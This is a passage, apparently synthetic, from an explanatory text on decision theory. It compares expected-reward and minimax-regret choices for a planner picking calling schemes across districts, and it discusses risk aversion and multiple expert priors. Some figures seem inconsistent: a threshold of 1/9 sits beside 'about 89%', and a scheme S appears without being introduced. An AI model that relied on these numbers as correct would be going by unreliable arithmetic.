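With a prior mean of 0.5, X's expected regret is 1 lower than Y's, but its maximum regret is 8 higher. A planner who must pick one scheme would choose X if ε is below 1/9 and Y if it is above. The planner only needs to decide whether their trust in the prior is above or below about 89%.

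### Many small decisions and one large one

Suppose 100 districts each choose a calling scheme, and p is independently 0 or 1 in each district with equal probability. Choosing X everywhere earns 5,000 on average, compared with 4,900 for Y. X earns more in total about 69% of the time, and with 2,500 districts it would do so about 99% of the time.

Over 100 districts, the total regret of choosing Y could reach 2,200, but only if p is 1 everywhere. The total regret of choosing X could reach 3,000, but it averages 1,500 and has only about a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 2,200. Applying minimax regret to each district separately therefore guards against an extremely unlikely run of bad luck.

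This argument depends on the prior being right. If p were 1 in only 40% of districts, X would earn on average 320 less than Y over 100 districts, and this loss would grow with the number of districts. The planner could correct the prior as results came in, if they revealed p. The argument also requires the districts to be independent. If they all depend on the same unknown response to the new calls, they amount to one large decision.

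Now suppose a ministry must choose one scheme for all 100 districts, a single p applies everywhere, and no other decisions can offset a bad result. X still earns 100 more than Y on average, but its regret is now 0 or 3,000 with equal probability, while Y's is 1,000 or 2,200.

Expected reward can still be appropriate here, because Savage's argument does not depend on repetition. A ministry that trusts its prior but dislikes very poor results can include that dislike in its utility. If utility is the square root of total reward, the expected utility is 66.5 for Y, 54.8 for S and 50 for X, so the ministry would choose Y without minimax regret. Risk aversion is therefore not enough to justify minimax regret, which also requires that the planner have no prior worth trusting.

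Gilboa and colleagues illustrate that situation with a government considering war against a country that may be developing nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the probability, and the best decision at 20% could differ from the best decision at 90%. They argue that the government can't defend such a serious choice with an arbitrary number. They suggest keeping the peace by default or planning for the worst case instead, but consider neither fully rational.

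The ministry could instead minimise the largest expected regret across its experts' probabilities. If their probabilities that p = 1 run from 20% to 90%, the largest expected regret is 2,400 for X, 2,080 for Y and 6,300 for S, so the ministry would choose Y. If the lowest probability rose to 40%, the largest expected regret for X would fall to 1,800 and the ministry would choose X.
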